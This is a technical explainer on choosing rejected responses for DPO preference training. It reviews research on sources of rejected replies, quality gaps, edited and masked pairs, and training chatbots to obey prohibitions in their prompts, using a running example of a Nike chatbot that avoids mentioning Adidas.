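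This recipe requires more sampling when violations are rare. If a model breaks a rule with probability $p$ on every prompt, the chance that $n$ samples include both a valid and an invalid reply is $1 - p^n - (1-p)^n$. With eight samples, the chance is 98% for a chatbot that names Adidas in 40% of its replies, but 8% for one that does so in 1%.

### The model's own failures

A rejected response is on-policy if the model being trained generated it. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) also counts responses from a recent checkpoint of that model. The argument for using on-policy rejected responses is that they contain the errors users would actually see. Lowering the probability of a reply that the model would never write may achieve nothing. If the chosen response comes from the same model, the two also share a style, so there are fewer accidental differences for the model to learn.

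The argument against using sampled responses as rejected responses is that many are near misses. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, give the example of a function that should return the largest number in a list. The correct code is `max(xs)`. One wrong answer, `min(xs)`, returns the smallest number. Another, `max(0, max(xs))`, fails only if every number is negative. If the second is the rejected response, DPO makes choosing the largest number more likely through the chosen response and less likely through the rejected one. These effects cancel, so training corrects only the error about zero. Near misses may also make displacement worse, since Razin and colleagues found that chosen responses lost more probability when the model represented the chosen and rejected responses similarly.

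There is also a statistical reason why on-policy responses may teach little. For responses sampled at random from a model $\pi$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\nabla\ln\pi(y|x)\big] = 0$$

so if an operator rejected random samples without checking them, their pushes on the weights would cancel out on average at the start of training. Failures are not a random sample, but their pushes may still largely cancel. For a 14-billion-parameter model, Cai and colleagues measured an average push of 1.56 from its own failures and 3.15 from those of a 0.5-billion-parameter model. The strength of the push can't be the whole explanation, however. Failures from the original 14B model, before any extra training, pushed harder than those from a 1.5B model (2.28 against 2.12) but produced a worse result.

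### Failures from smaller models

To isolate the effect of the rejected response, Cai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters and varied only where that response came from. For code, they first used SFT on GPT-4o's answers to 75,752 programming problems, then ran DPO on another 24,248. The chosen response was always a GPT-4o answer that passed its unit tests. The rejected response always failed at least one test and came from the model being trained, the original Qwen2.5 model of the same size, or a smaller Qwen2.5 model. The table shows the percentage of answers that passed the tests on 5,000 new problems, with four answers sampled per problem. "More SFT" means further training on the chosen responses alone.

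| Model trained | Before DPO | More SFT | DPO, own failures | DPO, original model's failures | DPO, smaller models' failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 55.6 | 56.3 | 52.7 | 54.6 | 57.4–58.5 |
| 14B | 60.2 | 60.9 | 58.2 | 59.6 | 61.6–62.6 |
| 32B | 62.9 | 64.5 | 63.1 | 63.9 | 64.7–65.5 |
| 72B | 65.2 | 65.0 | 65.1 | 65.9 | 66.7–67.5 |

All 18 combinations that used a smaller model to generate the rejected responses beat both same-size sources. DPO with on-policy failures made the 7B and 14B models worse than they were before training. Generating the rejected responses with a smaller model took 0.9% to 50.1% of the computation required with the original same-size model.

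The advantage shrinks with greedy decoding, where the software always picks the most likely token. The 72B model solves 68.3% of problems after training on the original model's failures, and 68.1% to 68.6% after training on those of smaller models. The 14B model trained on its own failures solves 63.3% with greedy decoding but 58.2% with sampling. That gap of 5.1 points was 1.5 before DPO. Training against its own answers seems to have moved probability to worse alternatives while leaving its top answer mostly intact. A chatbot that samples its replies would produce some of those alternatives.

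Results on other tests were less uniform. On average across four outside programming benchmarks, 16 of the 18 combinations beat both same-size sources. In separate runs on mathematics, 11 of 14 did so on the MATH-500 benchmark. The three exceptions, all with the 72B model, fell short by at most 0.3 points. Failures from small Llama models also worked well, so the two models need not belong to the same family.

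For the 14B model, Cai and colleagues then replaced a random share of the original model's failures with failures from Llama 3.2 1B. The score rose from 59.73% with none replaced to 61.58% with a quarter replaced, 62.04% with half, 62.67% with three quarters and 63.28% with all. Replacing the first quarter produced about half the gain.

### Answers to the wrong problem

A smaller model's failed answer might help as a rejected response because it contains a specific mistake, or because it resembles weak code in general. To separate these explanations, Cai and colleagues assigned smaller models' failures to different problems, renamed each function to fit its new problem, and checked that the code still failed. In another version, they scrambled the code tokens in these reassigned answers, and in a third, they replaced the rejected responses with gibberish of the same length. The scores are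 again percentages of sampled answers that passed.

| Model trained | More SFT | Gibberish | Scrambled | Reassigned | Original pairing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 56.30 | 57.37 | 57.90 | 58.65 | 58.53 |
| 14B | 60.89 | 60.92 | 61.65 | 61.97 | 62.63 |
| 32B | 64.50 | 64.52 | 65.20 | 65.25 | 65.53 |
| 72B | 65.00 | 65.24 | 65.69 | 66.36 | 67.53 |

For the three larger models, training against gibberish worked hardly better than only imitating the chosen answers, even though DPO lowered the probability of gibberish more than that of real code. Reassigned code kept between about half and all of the advantage over gibberish, and even scrambled code, which no longer runs, kept some of it. A good part of the benefit therefore seems to come from moving the model away from the kind of code weak models write, rather than from correcting the mistake in any particular answer.

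### How likely the rejected response already is

Smaller models' failures tend to be less likely under the reference model than the trained model's own failures. To test whether this matters, Cai and colleagues sampled eight failures per problem from each source and scored each by its average log-probability per token under the 14B reference model. They chose failure $j$ with probability proportional to $\exp(-\gamma\tilde{s}_j)$, where $\tilde{s}_j$ is its score relative to the other candidates for the same problem. A positive $\gamma$ favours unlikely failures, a negative $\gamma$ favours likely ones, and zero gives every candidate the same chance. They kept only problems where the three selected failures passed the same share of tests and had nearly the same length.

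| Source of failures | Unlikely ones | Random choice | Likely ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 63.34 | 63.08 | 62.75 |
| 1.5B | 63.14 | 62.39 | 61.88 |
| 3B | 63.12 | 62.86 | 62.66 |
| 7B | 62.10 | 62.07 | 61.47 |
| Original 14B | 59.91 | 59.42 | 59.46 |

Unlikely failures did best for every source, and the gap was largest for the 1.5B model. Some of the gaps are small, though, and the random-choice scores differ by up to 0.55 points from those in the main experiment, which used the same sources but a slightly different set of problems.

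Likelihood also explains little of the difference between sources. The unlikely failures from the original 14B model had an average log-probability of −0.363 per token, the same as the randomly chosen failures from the 3B model, but the 3B model's failures led to a score almost three points higher. Cai and colleagues conclude that good rejected responses keep the structure of the task while being unlikely under the reference model. Given the gap in scores, at least one other property also seems to matter, but they did not identify it from any of the training statistics they examined.

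### The transfer bound

Cai and colleagues also derived a condition that guarantees one source of rejected responses will produce a better model than another. Switching sources changes the first training step. The new source produces a better model if this change has a positive component along the direction in weight space that would improve the model's score fastest at the start of training, and if training is short enough.

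To put this in symbols, let $\phi(x,y)$ be a list of features of response $y$ to prompt $x$, such as the gradient of its log-probability. Let $\hat{u}$ be the direction of fastest improvement, scaled to length one, and $\bar\phi_0(x)$ the average features of rejected responses from the old source. The transfer score of a new rejected response is

$$k(x,y) = \langle \hat{u},\ \bar\phi_0(x) - \phi(x,y)\rangle$$

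It is positive if using $y$ in place of an old response moves the first step in a better direction. For a source $Q$, let $a_Q$ be the average size of $k$, ignoring its sign, and $c_Q$ the share of that total which comes from negative values. The bound is

$$U_Q - U_0 \ \ge\ \frac{\beta\tau\lVert u\rVert}{2}\,a_Q(1-2c_Q) - E$$

where $U_Q$ and $U_0$ are the expected scores after training on the new and old sources, $\tau$ is the sum of the step sizes, and $\lVert u\rVert$ is the rate of improvement along $\hat{u}$. The error term $E$ grows with the square of $\tau$, so the guarantee disappears if training goes on too long. The first term is positive only if less than half of the movement along $\hat{u}$ goes the wrong way.

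In the largest-number example, let the first feature be 1 for code that picks the largest number and −1 for code that picks the smallest, and let the second be 1 for code that adds the wrong floor at zero. The old rejected response is neutral text with both features at zero. If $\hat{u} = (0.8, -0.6)$, the model mainly needs to get better at picking the largest number, and `min(xs)` has a transfer score of 0.8 while the near miss has −0.2. If the floor at zero is the model's main fault, $\hat{u}$ might be $(0.2, -0.98)$, which gives the near miss a score of 0.78 and `min(xs)` only 0.2.

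Under the bound, the best rejected responses are those that correct whatever most lowers the score, and these need not come from a small model. The bound helped to suggest the experiments, but it could not be used to predict which model would supply the best rejected responses, because nobody can observe $a_Q$ and $c_Q$ directly in a real network.

### Evidence for on-policy pairs

Li and Khashabi (2025), in *SIMPLEMIX*, reach a seemingly opposite conclusion about code and mathematics. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on pairs sampled from the model itself (on-policy) or written by a range of other models (off-policy). On AlpacaEval 2, on-policy pairs gave a higher win rate than off-policy pairs for mathematics (by 5.7 points) and coding (by 7.0), but a lower one for two kinds of open-ended request, creative writing (by 2.9) and recommendations (by 3.3). An equal mix had the highest overall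 win rate, at 29.4%, compared with 27.3% for on-policy pairs and 27.9% for off-policy pairs.

In Li and Khashabi's on-policy pairs, both responses come from the model, whereas the chosen response in the code experiments always came from GPT-4o. The benefit Li and Khashabi found could therefore come from the chosen response, or from both responses having the same source. They also used a model judge, while Cai and colleagues ran unit tests.

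The best source of pairs also depends on the stage of training. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, found that a first round of on-policy pairs raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct by 9.5 points, three times as much as pairs from other models. For Zephyr-7B, which had only been through SFT, on-policy pairs added 5.6 points and pairs from other models added 12.7. After Zephyr had trained on pairs from other models, a second round added 12.5 points with on-policy pairs and 3.0 with pairs from other models. They suggest that a model first needs varied examples and later benefits more from good samples of its own. Nike would probably start from a finished chat model, so the Llama result is more relevant.

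### Pairs from weak models

A model can learn from the difference between two responses even if neither is as good as what it can already write. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) trained the 8-billion-parameter Tülu-3-8B-SFT to prefer answers from Qwen 2.5 3B to answers from Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Its average score on 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4, although the 3B model scores only 57.5. Training on Tülu's original preference data, which has answers from much stronger models and labels from GPT-4o, gave 63.0.

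They also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer its own answers to those of its 3B sibling, a pairing that needs no outside teacher. Its average on eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3. Training it to imitate its own answers instead lowered the average to 62.7, and reversing the pairs lowered it to 63.2. The gain is small, but the method requires few resources and could suit an operator with no stronger model available.

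A rejected response can also be too good. When Geng and colleagues trained Tülu to prefer a 72B model's answers to those of a 32B or 14B model, Tülu got worse and assigned lower probability to both the preferred and rejected answers. They suspect that training was lowering the probability of answers better than Tülu's own.

### Shortcuts from mixed sources

When the chosen and rejected responses come from different models, training can succeed by distinguishing the two models' outputs. *More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied this in safety training. Six models of 7 to 8 billion parameters underwent SFT on general and safety data, then DPO on 10,000 prompts with response pairs from various sources. The table shows the share of 100 harmful requests that received a fully harmful reply, averaged over the six models.

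| Chosen and rejected responses | How the chosen one was picked | Harmful replies |
|---|---|---|
| Both from the model itself | Reward model | 14% |
| Both from a pool of 11 models | Reward model | 22% |
| Both from the original human-labelled dataset | Human judges | 26% |
| GPT-4o's over the model's own | By source | 54% |
| A larger open model's over the model's own | By source | 55% |

With GPT-4o's answers as the chosen responses, the training loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps. A simple linear classifier could also distinguish the chosen responses from the rejected ones nearly every time. Because DPO's gradient shrinks as the margin between chosen and rejected responses grows, a model that has learned to favour GPT-4o's style gets little further training signal about safety. Wang and colleagues could not identify which features the model used as a shortcut. In similar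 pairs with human-chosen responses, they equalised average length, removed stray formatting and matched relevance to the prompt, but the share of harmful replies went from 51% to 49%, 60% and 53%, respectively.

How the pairs were labelled may matter even more than the shortcut. In the last two rows, nobody checked that the rejected response was less safe than the chosen one. The models had already been through safety training, so some of their rejected responses were probably good refusals. The pool of 11 models also mixes sources, but there a reward model compared the responses, and the rate was less than half as high.

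The code results also fit poorly with a general rule against mixed sources. After SFT on GPT-4o's answers, a student probably writes more like GPT-4o than a small untrained model does. The small model's failures should therefore make the shortcut easier, yet they worked better. The risk may be greater in safety training, since Wang and colleagues found hardly any difference between sources on general benchmarks.

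### Checking that the rejected response is invalid

For problem solving, whether the rejected response is wrong seems to matter surprisingly little. Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model on four kinds of pairs built from the same 3,500 mathematics problems. Pairs that preferred a correct answer to an incorrect one worked best, raising accuracy from about 71.1% to 73.0%. The other three kinds, which had two correct answers, two incorrect answers, or an incorrect answer preferred to a correct one, also helped, and the worst of them reached 71.9%. Much of what the model learns from a worked solution apparently has little to do with the final answer.

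Labels matter far more for a feature that a program can count. Geng and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on pairs of responses with different numbers of bold section headings, then counted the headings in its replies to new prompts.

| Training | Headings per reply |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on responses with two headings | 2.9 |
| DPO, two headings over three | 1.1 |
| DPO, three headings over three | 6.1 |
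| DPO, three headings over two | 81.1 |

Pairs with equal counts had almost no effect, and reversing the labels turned a large reduction into a very large increase. Likewise, a pair with reversed labels would teach Nike's chatbot to mention Adidas. If Nike accepts polite refusals to discuss Adidas, it has to keep them out of the rejected responses, even though a search for the name flags them.

DPO also reduced the headings further than imitation did, even though every chosen response still contained two. This supports using preference pairs to suppress an output, but shows how far training can overshoot. When trained in the opposite direction, the model learned to turn nearly every word into a heading.

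### From correctness to suppression

The code and mathematics results of Cai and colleagues measure correctness, not how often a model produces a named output. Code can fail in many ways, so moving a model away from weak code in general may raise its score. Nike's chatbot has one specific fault, which is mentioning Adidas. In terms of the transfer bound, the direction of improvement would mostly concern that name, and the best rejected response might be one that is nearly acceptable, such as a helpful reply that adds a sentence about Adidas. But such a reply shares most of its text with a valid one, so displacement remains a risk.

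Some work on suppression already comes closer to this question. RealGuardrails, a dataset for training models to obey system prompts, takes its rejected responses from Mistral 7B. ParaPO, which trains models not to copy text, compares training on memorised passages with training on random ones. DharmaOCR, a system for transcribing documents, keeps outputs that get stuck in loops as rejected examples.

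A direct test would vary only the source of the rejected responses, all of which would name Adidas. The model and conversations would stay the same, as would the chosen responses, all valid replies from that model. The rejected responses could be the model's own violations, a smaller model's violations, a smaller model's violations from different conversations, or gibberish with the name inserted. The last two would show how much of the effect comes from the name alone. Over several training runs, researchers would measure the violation rate on new conversations, over-suppression on questions where mentioning Adidas is acceptable, and reply quality. Repeating the test with chosen responses from a stronger model would show whether mixing sources causes the problem seen in safety training.

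## How much the rejected response should differ from the chosen one

Nike has to decide how closely its rejected replies should resemble the chosen ones, whatever their source. Some researchers want a wide gap in quality, so that each pair gives a clear signal. Others want two nearly identical replies, so that the model can learn only from the fault. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) takes the second approach. A stronger model revises the target model's answer, and the revision becomes the chosen reply and the original the rejected one. Of the four datasets the paper compares, the one built this way has the pairs with the most tokens in common and the fewest character edits between them.

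The two camps are partly measuring different things, because a pair of responses can differ little in wording but a lot in quality. For example, adding a sentence about Adidas to a reply that recommends a wide Nike shoe barely changes the text, but Nike can no longer use the reply.

### How much the chosen response matters

Pan and colleagues, in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, worked out which model minimises the DPO loss when the chosen responses come from one distribution, $\pi_w$, and the rejected ones come independently from another, $\pi_l$. To see how this works, take any two replies $a$ and $b$. The data prefer $a$ to $b$ in proportion to $\pi_w(a)\pi_l(b)$, and $b$ to $a$ in proportion to $\pi_w(b)\pi_l(a)$. The loss is lowest when the model's preferences match these proportions, which gives

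$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y|x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y|x)}{\pi_l(y|x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Training favours replies that are more common among the chosen responses than among the rejected ones. Suppose two sets of rejected responses differ only in kinds of reply that hardly ever occur among the chosen ones. The ratio of chosen to rejected frequency for those replies is close to zero with either set, so the resulting models should be similar. Pan and colleagues conclude that making bad rejected responses even worse brings little improvement.

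They also argue that the chosen responses limit how good the model can become. If $\beta = 1$ and the rejected responses come from the reference model, the formula reduces to $\pi_w$, so the model learns to write exactly like the chosen responses. But $\beta$ is usually closer to 0.1, which raises the ratio to the tenth power and puts the optimum well beyond the chosen responses. In Geng and colleagues' experiment with section headings, for example, the chosen responses had three headings and the trained model wrote 81.

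Pan and colleagues had a reward model rank five responses to each prompt from best to worst. They then trained the SFT-only version of Tülu 3 8B on different combinations from two public datasets. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. The rate before DPO was 12.7%.

| Chosen | Rejected | Open Assistant 2 | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | Worst | 20.9 | 36.5 |
| Best | Low | 19.2 | 34.5 |
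| Best | Medium | 19.3 | 34.2 |
| Best | High | 19.6 | 33.6 |
| High | Worst | 17.4 | 30.9 |
| Medium | Worst | 17.0 | 26.7 |
| Low | Worst | 15.2 | 25.8 |

On UltraFeedback, changing the rejected response moved the win rate by at most 2.9 points, while changing the chosen one moved it by 10.7. A better chosen response also widens the gap between the two responses, so the researchers built further datasets to separate the effects. Better chosen responses added 7.1 points in one comparison and 8.7 in another when the gap stayed roughly constant. A wider gap added only 0.8 and 1.4 points when the chosen responses were identical.

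IFEval, which uses checkable instructions, is the benchmark closest to suppression. All seven combinations from Open Assistant 2 lowered the model's IFEval score, from 74.3 to between 66.5 and 72.7. Training on the low-quality chosen responses gave the lowest score.

Pan and colleagues also studied a version of DPO whose rejected responses are fresh, unfiltered samples from the model in training. They showed that for small $\beta$ this is close to SFT on the chosen responses plus a penalty for moving away from the reference model. In their tests the two methods had similar win rates (19.0% and 18.7% on one dataset, 37.6% and 35.8% on the other). This fits the earlier result that the pushes from random samples cancel out on average. It does not make rejected responses redundant for suppression, because there an operator rejects only the samples that break the rule.

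### Evidence for a wide gap

Geng and colleagues give more weight to the gap between the chosen and rejected responses. They removed from UltraFeedback all responses by models near or above the level of Llama 3, then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the remaining pairs. SFT on the chosen responses lowered the model's average on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, but DPO on the same pairs raised it to 64.5. They conclude that the chosen response can be worse than what the model already writes, as long as it isn't much worse. When the chosen responses met that condition, the size of the gap mattered most in their experiments.

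Lee and colleagues trained on pairs of mathematics solutions, always taking the rejected ones from the same 3-billion-parameter model and the chosen ones from increasingly strong models. Scores in science and programming rose steadily, while those in mathematics barely changed. The chosen solutions improved as the gap widened, so either could explain this result. The researchers also had a judge model rate each solution's reasoning. Training on the 5,000 pairs with the widest gaps in these ratings worked at least as well as training on all 16,500, but those pairs may also have had the best chosen solutions.

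A pair's value also depends on the model. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, found that some pairs that helped one model harmed another. They estimated how much a training step on each of 5,000 pairs would lower the DPO loss on separate validation pairs, sorted the pairs into thirds by this estimate, and continued training on each third. The middle third gave a steady improvement on new pairs, while the bottom third made the model worse and the top third led to overfitting. The estimate tends to be higher for pairs that the model already separates by a wide margin, so the result favours pairs that are neither too easy nor too hard.

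All these studies measured general ability or preference accuracy, not how often a model broke a rule. A reply either mentions Adidas or doesn't, so the two replies in each of Nike's pairs already differ as much as they can on the rule itself. Pan and colleagues' results suggest that Nike should spend its effort on making the chosen replies more helpful, but they don't show whether the rejected replies should have other faults too.

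### Matching the rejected responses to the change

Won, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Information*, start from the model the operator wants to end up with, $\pi^*$. If the chosen responses come from the reference model, the ideal distribution for the rejected ones is

$$\pi_l(y) \propto \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{1+\beta}}{\pi^*(y)^{\beta}}$$

Setting $\pi_w = \pi_{\text{ref}}$ in Pan and colleagues' formula and solving for $\pi_l$ gives the same expression. Replies that should become rarer must therefore be more common among the rejected responses than among the chosen ones. All other replies should keep the same proportions to one another in both sets.

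In the earlier example, ideal suppression raised the probability of the valid answer from 0.30 to 0.60, lowered that of the invalid answer from 0.50 to about 0.00005, and raised that of everything else from 0.20 to 0.40. With $\beta = 0.1$, the formula makes 73% of the rejected responses invalid, 16% valid and 11% something else. The ratio of valid to other responses is still three to two, because suppression should not change their relative probabilities.

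The right amount of contrast therefore depends on the change the operator wants. To stop a chatbot from mentioning Adidas without changing anything else, the rejected replies should match the chosen ones in length, tone and subject. To make a weak model better at conversation in general, the rejected replies should be worse in many ways. The formula describes the two sets of responses as a whole, so the two replies in a pair don't have to be nearly identical. For example, their lengths can differ as long as the two sets have the same average length.

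However, the formula is hard to use in practice. In the example, the chosen responses come from the unchanged reference model, so half of them would be invalid. If an operator sorts replies with a program, every chosen response is valid and every rejected one is invalid, and the loss then has no finite optimum. Won and colleagues tested the formula only on artificial distributions, where DPO recovered the intended model more closely than SimPO, ORPO and two other losses did.

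Pan and colleagues' formula also shows how far training can amplify an accidental difference. Suppose 60% of the chosen replies and 40% of the rejected ones open with a greeting, and greetings are unrelated to the rest of the reply. The odds ratio is $(0.6/0.4)/(0.4/0.6) = 2.25$. At $\beta = 0.1$, the optimum multiplies the model's odds of greeting the customer by $2.25^{10}$, or about 3,300. Training normally stops long before the optimum, but it still makes greetings more likely.

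### Rejected responses made by editing

One way to avoid accidental differences is to make the rejected response by corrupting a valid one. Lahlou, Abubaker and Hacid (2024), in *PORT*, did this with solutions to the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. The prompt was a problem followed by the first few steps of its solution, and the chosen response was the correct next step. To make the rejected response, they replaced each digit in that step with a random one and changed nothing else, so the two responses had the same length, wording and layout.

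Fine-tuning Falcon2-11B on the correct steps first raised its accuracy on GSM8K from 54.66% to 55.43%. DPO on the damaged steps then raised it to 58.91%, a relative gain of 7.77% over the original model. Accuracy on AQuA, a harder set of algebra problems, rose from 31.50% to 35.04%. Accuracy on ARC, a set of science questions that need little arithmetic, did not improve (76.11% before and 76.02% after). The preference pairs differed in their numbers, and the model had learned something about numbers.

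Lahlou and colleagues argue that a rejected step should be almost correct, or contain a mistake that a person or a model would plausibly make. They also tried steps written by weaker models, randomising the digits because some of those steps were valid. These worked less well on GSM8K, with 53.68% for Gemma-2B and 56.10% for Llama-7B, although Llama-7B's steps raised the ARC score to 77.05%. Cai and colleagues later found a clear advantage for smaller models' failures in programming, so the advantage of edited responses may not extend to whole answers. Randomising digits can also turn 18 into 07, and a model may learn to avoid odd-looking numbers without getting better at arithmetic.

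*Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (Hossain and Karmaker, 2026) uses rejected responses with more plausible errors. Its task gives a model two accounts of the same event and asks for the statements on which they agree, those on which they conflict, or those found in only one account. The chosen response is the correct list. The rejected response is a faulty list of similar length from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. If the correct list has eight items, for example, the faulty one must have six to ten. When no suitable list exists, a program creates a faulty one by altering the correct list.

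The program can remove items, add wrong ones or swap right ones for wrong ones. Hossain and Karmaker used swaps most often because a swap keeps the number of items the same, so the model can't identify the better list by its length. The wrong items come from the same two accounts. For a list of conflicts, the program might insert two statements that agree with each other. Such an item has the right subject and style, so the model has to recognise the relation between the statements to reject it.

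Despite this care, DPO did poorly. The table shows F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100. Missed and spurious items both lower the score. The "prompt" columns show the best of three prompting methods for each model.

| Model | Conflict: prompt | DPO | SFT | Agreement: prompt | DPO | SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 7.9 | 6.9 | 42.2 | 18.3 | 24.0 | 55.5 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1.2 | 2.9 | 34.0 | 4.8 | 18.7 | 50.2 |
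| Qwen3 4B | 20.7 | 15.2 | 48.4 | 36.7 | 42.8 | 57.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 22.7 | 18.6 | 50.8 | 40.7 | 46.3 | 60.0 |

For conflicts, DPO did worse than prompting in three of the four models, while SFT on the correct lists did far better in all four. Hossain and Karmaker suggest that pairs differing in only a few items give too weak a signal. This is plausible, but they did not test it by training on pairs that differ more. The models also had to learn a task they could barely do, and imitating correct lists suits that better than learning a preference between two lists. Nike's chatbot can already write a good reply without mentioning Adidas, so it has much less to learn.

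An edit can also replace only the part of a response where the model went wrong. *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (2026) describes how an editor's correction and the model's original wording could form a DPO pair, with everything before the error as the prompt. The paper's experiments train the model to imitate the correction, and a comparison with DPO is left to later work.

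### Masking the loss

DPO can penalise faultless text even when the rejected response differs from the chosen one by only a small edit. Tokens before the first difference have identical log-probabilities in both responses, which cancel in the margin. After that point, the same words follow different text, so their log-probabilities no longer cancel. If only the first word of a rejected response is faulty, DPO also penalises the rest.

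Masking leaves selected tokens out of the calculation. With a mask $m_t$ that is 1 for tokens that count and 0 for the rest, each response contributes

$$\sum_t m_t \ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t|x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t|x,y_{<t})}$$

to the margin in place of its full log-probability ratio.

The Ling Team at Ant Group (2025), in *Every FLOP Counts*, used pairs with identical reasoning and different formatting to correct formatting mistakes that their models still made after ordinary DPO. They masked everything except the formatting, so that training would not penalise sound reasoning in the rejected response. Scores rose on all seven benchmarks in their comparison, which require specific formats. The gain was 6.6 points on GaoKao, a set of Chinese university entrance questions, and 0.5 on the mathematics benchmark MATH. The team did not report a run without the mask, so it isn't clear how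 much of the gain came from masking.

The Ling Team also tried to make DPO less sensitive to length by adding a term to the loss. This shortened responses, but plain DPO gave better results, especially in mathematics and programming. They suspect that the term penalised the long solutions that hard problems need. Balancing the lengths of chosen and rejected responses in the data avoids this risk because it doesn't favour short or long answers.

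### Three rejected responses for one rule

Suppose Nike's website sends customers' questions to a model with the instruction "Reply in JSON only". JSON is a strict data format for other programs to read, and those programs fail if there is any text outside the data record. A customer asks whether a shoe is in stock in size 44. The chosen response is `{"in_stock": true, "size": 44}`, and the table shows three candidates for the rejected response.

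| Kind | Rejected response |
|---|---|
| Minimal edit | `Answer: {"in_stock": true, "size": 44}` |
| Natural failure | `Great question! Yes, we have that shoe in size 44. Here is the data: {"in_stock": true, "size": 44} Happy running!` |
| Unrelated bad answer | `You can return unworn shoes within 30 days.` |

The minimally edited response has the right content and tone, so the model can learn little except to leave out the extra word. But it may learn to avoid only that particular word. If every rejected response starts with "Answer:", the model could switch to "Result:", so the openings need to vary. The extra word also always makes the rejected response slightly longer. A response such as `{'in_stock': true, 'size': 44}` is the same length as the chosen one but still invalid, because JSON requires double quotation marks. However, it trains against a different fault, so it is useful only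 if the model sometimes makes that mistake. Pairs of similar responses also carry a risk of likelihood displacement.

The natural failure shows what the model does wrong, but it is also much longer and friendlier than the chosen response. From many such pairs, the model could learn to be brief and cold, and might then leave out optional fields or write a curt sentence in a field meant for a message to the customer. Masking the record inside the rejected response would stop DPO from penalising the correct data. To balance length and tone, Nike could add chosen responses with long records and friendly messages, and short rejected ones such as "Yes, it is."

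The unrelated answer also breaks the rule, but it is off topic. The model can distinguish the two responses by topic alone, and each pair has less effect on training as the margin grows, so the model may learn little about JSON. If many rejected responses concern returns, it may also become less likely to discuss returns when a customer asks about them.

Counting can reveal some of these problems before training. If the chosen response is shorter in 95% of pairs, a model that always prefers the shorter response will get 95% of them right, and Nike should add pairs with a longer chosen response until the share is close to half. It can also count greetings, exclamation marks and common topics in the chosen and rejected responses. After training, the test should include questions that need a long record or a friendly message, and questions without the JSON instruction, which should still get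 an answer in ordinary prose.

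## Training a model to obey prohibitions written in its prompt

An operator can keep the rule in the system prompt and train one model to obey such rules, instead of training a separate model for every forbidden name. Each preference pair contrasts a reply that follows the rule in the prompt with one that breaks it.

Researchers have trained models to obey prompts that forbid certain topics, contain rules from real chatbots, or prohibit copying text from training data. Training usually reduced violations more than prompting alone, but how much more depended heavily on the comparison prompt.

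### Forbidden topics

Castricato and colleagues call the forbidden topic the Pink Elephant and its permitted alternative the Grey Elephant. To create conversations in which the forbidden topic comes up naturally, they had GPT-4 list everyday subjects and then about 2,500 pairs of rivals, which they checked by hand. They then used StableBeluga2, an open model with 70 billion parameters, to plan and write conversations that start with the permitted topic and end with the chatbot mentioning the forbidden one. Without the planning step, the conversations were not fluent or realistic enough.

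The same model then criticised the chatbot's last reply and rewrote it without the forbidden topic. The researchers hid the plan at this stage, because a model that could see it tended to leave the topic in. The original reply became the rejected response, and the rewrite became the chosen one. They call this method Direct Principle Feedback. It shortens an older method, Constitutional AI, in which a model imitates its revised answers and a later stage samples new replies and ranks them. Pairing the original reply with its revision makes the ranking unnecessary. Because one model writes both replies, they differ less in style than replies from two models would.

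Filters removed a conversation if the chatbot mentioned the topic too early, if the original last reply did not mention it, or if the rewrite still did. The filters compared meaning as well as spelling, so they could catch some indirect mentions. The final dataset has 162,000 conversations in 29 subject areas. Producing it took about 2,000 hours on A100 graphics processors, and prototyping took another 20,000 to 30,000 hours. At an assumed $2 an hour, production cost about $4,000 and prototyping cost $40,000 to $60,000.

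Castricato and colleagues ran DPO on OpenHermes 7B and 13B, two chat models built on Llama 2. They set β to 0.5, five times the common value, to keep the models the same in other respects. The 7B model avoided the forbidden topic in 65.6% of validation conversations before training, 80.2% after one pass through the data and 82.8% after three. They used one pass for the final models.

For the test, each model rewrote the last reply in conversations about rivals it had not seen in training. GPT-4 judged whether the reply mentioned the forbidden topic. The table shows the percentage of replies that did.

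| Model | No rule in the prompt | Rule in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes 7B | 33 | 36 |
| OpenHermes 7B after DPO | 34 | 17 |
| OpenHermes 13B | 34 | 34 |
| OpenHermes 13B after DPO | 34 | 15 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 33 | 25 |
| GPT-4 | 33 | 13 |

The rule in the prompt did not help the original OpenHermes models, but after training it cut mentions by half or more. Without the rule, the trained models mentioned the topic as often as before, which is what a firm with many clients needs. Training could also have taught the models to avoid every competitor's name regardless of the prompt, since that too would have favoured the chosen responses. The variety of names probably helped prevent this, because few names would have appeared in the rejected responses often enough for the models to learn to avoid them under every prompt.

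The training hardly changed the models' general ability. On MT-Bench, which scores conversations out of ten, the 7B model rose from 5.19 to 5.28 and the 13B model fell from 6.28 to 6.09. Both models' averages on four standard benchmarks rose by less than a point.

To check GPT-4's judgments, two of the researchers labelled 200 replies without knowing which model had written them. GPT-4 agreed with one researcher on 98.5% of replies and with the other on 94.5%, while the two agreed with each other on 95.5%. GPT-4 was therefore about as reliable as a person here. Errors of this size still make it hard to tell whether GPT-4, at 13%, really did better than the trained 13B model, at 15%. The test set also covers only about 50 pairs of rivals, 2% of the total, so many of its thousands of conversations share a pair and are not independent of each other.

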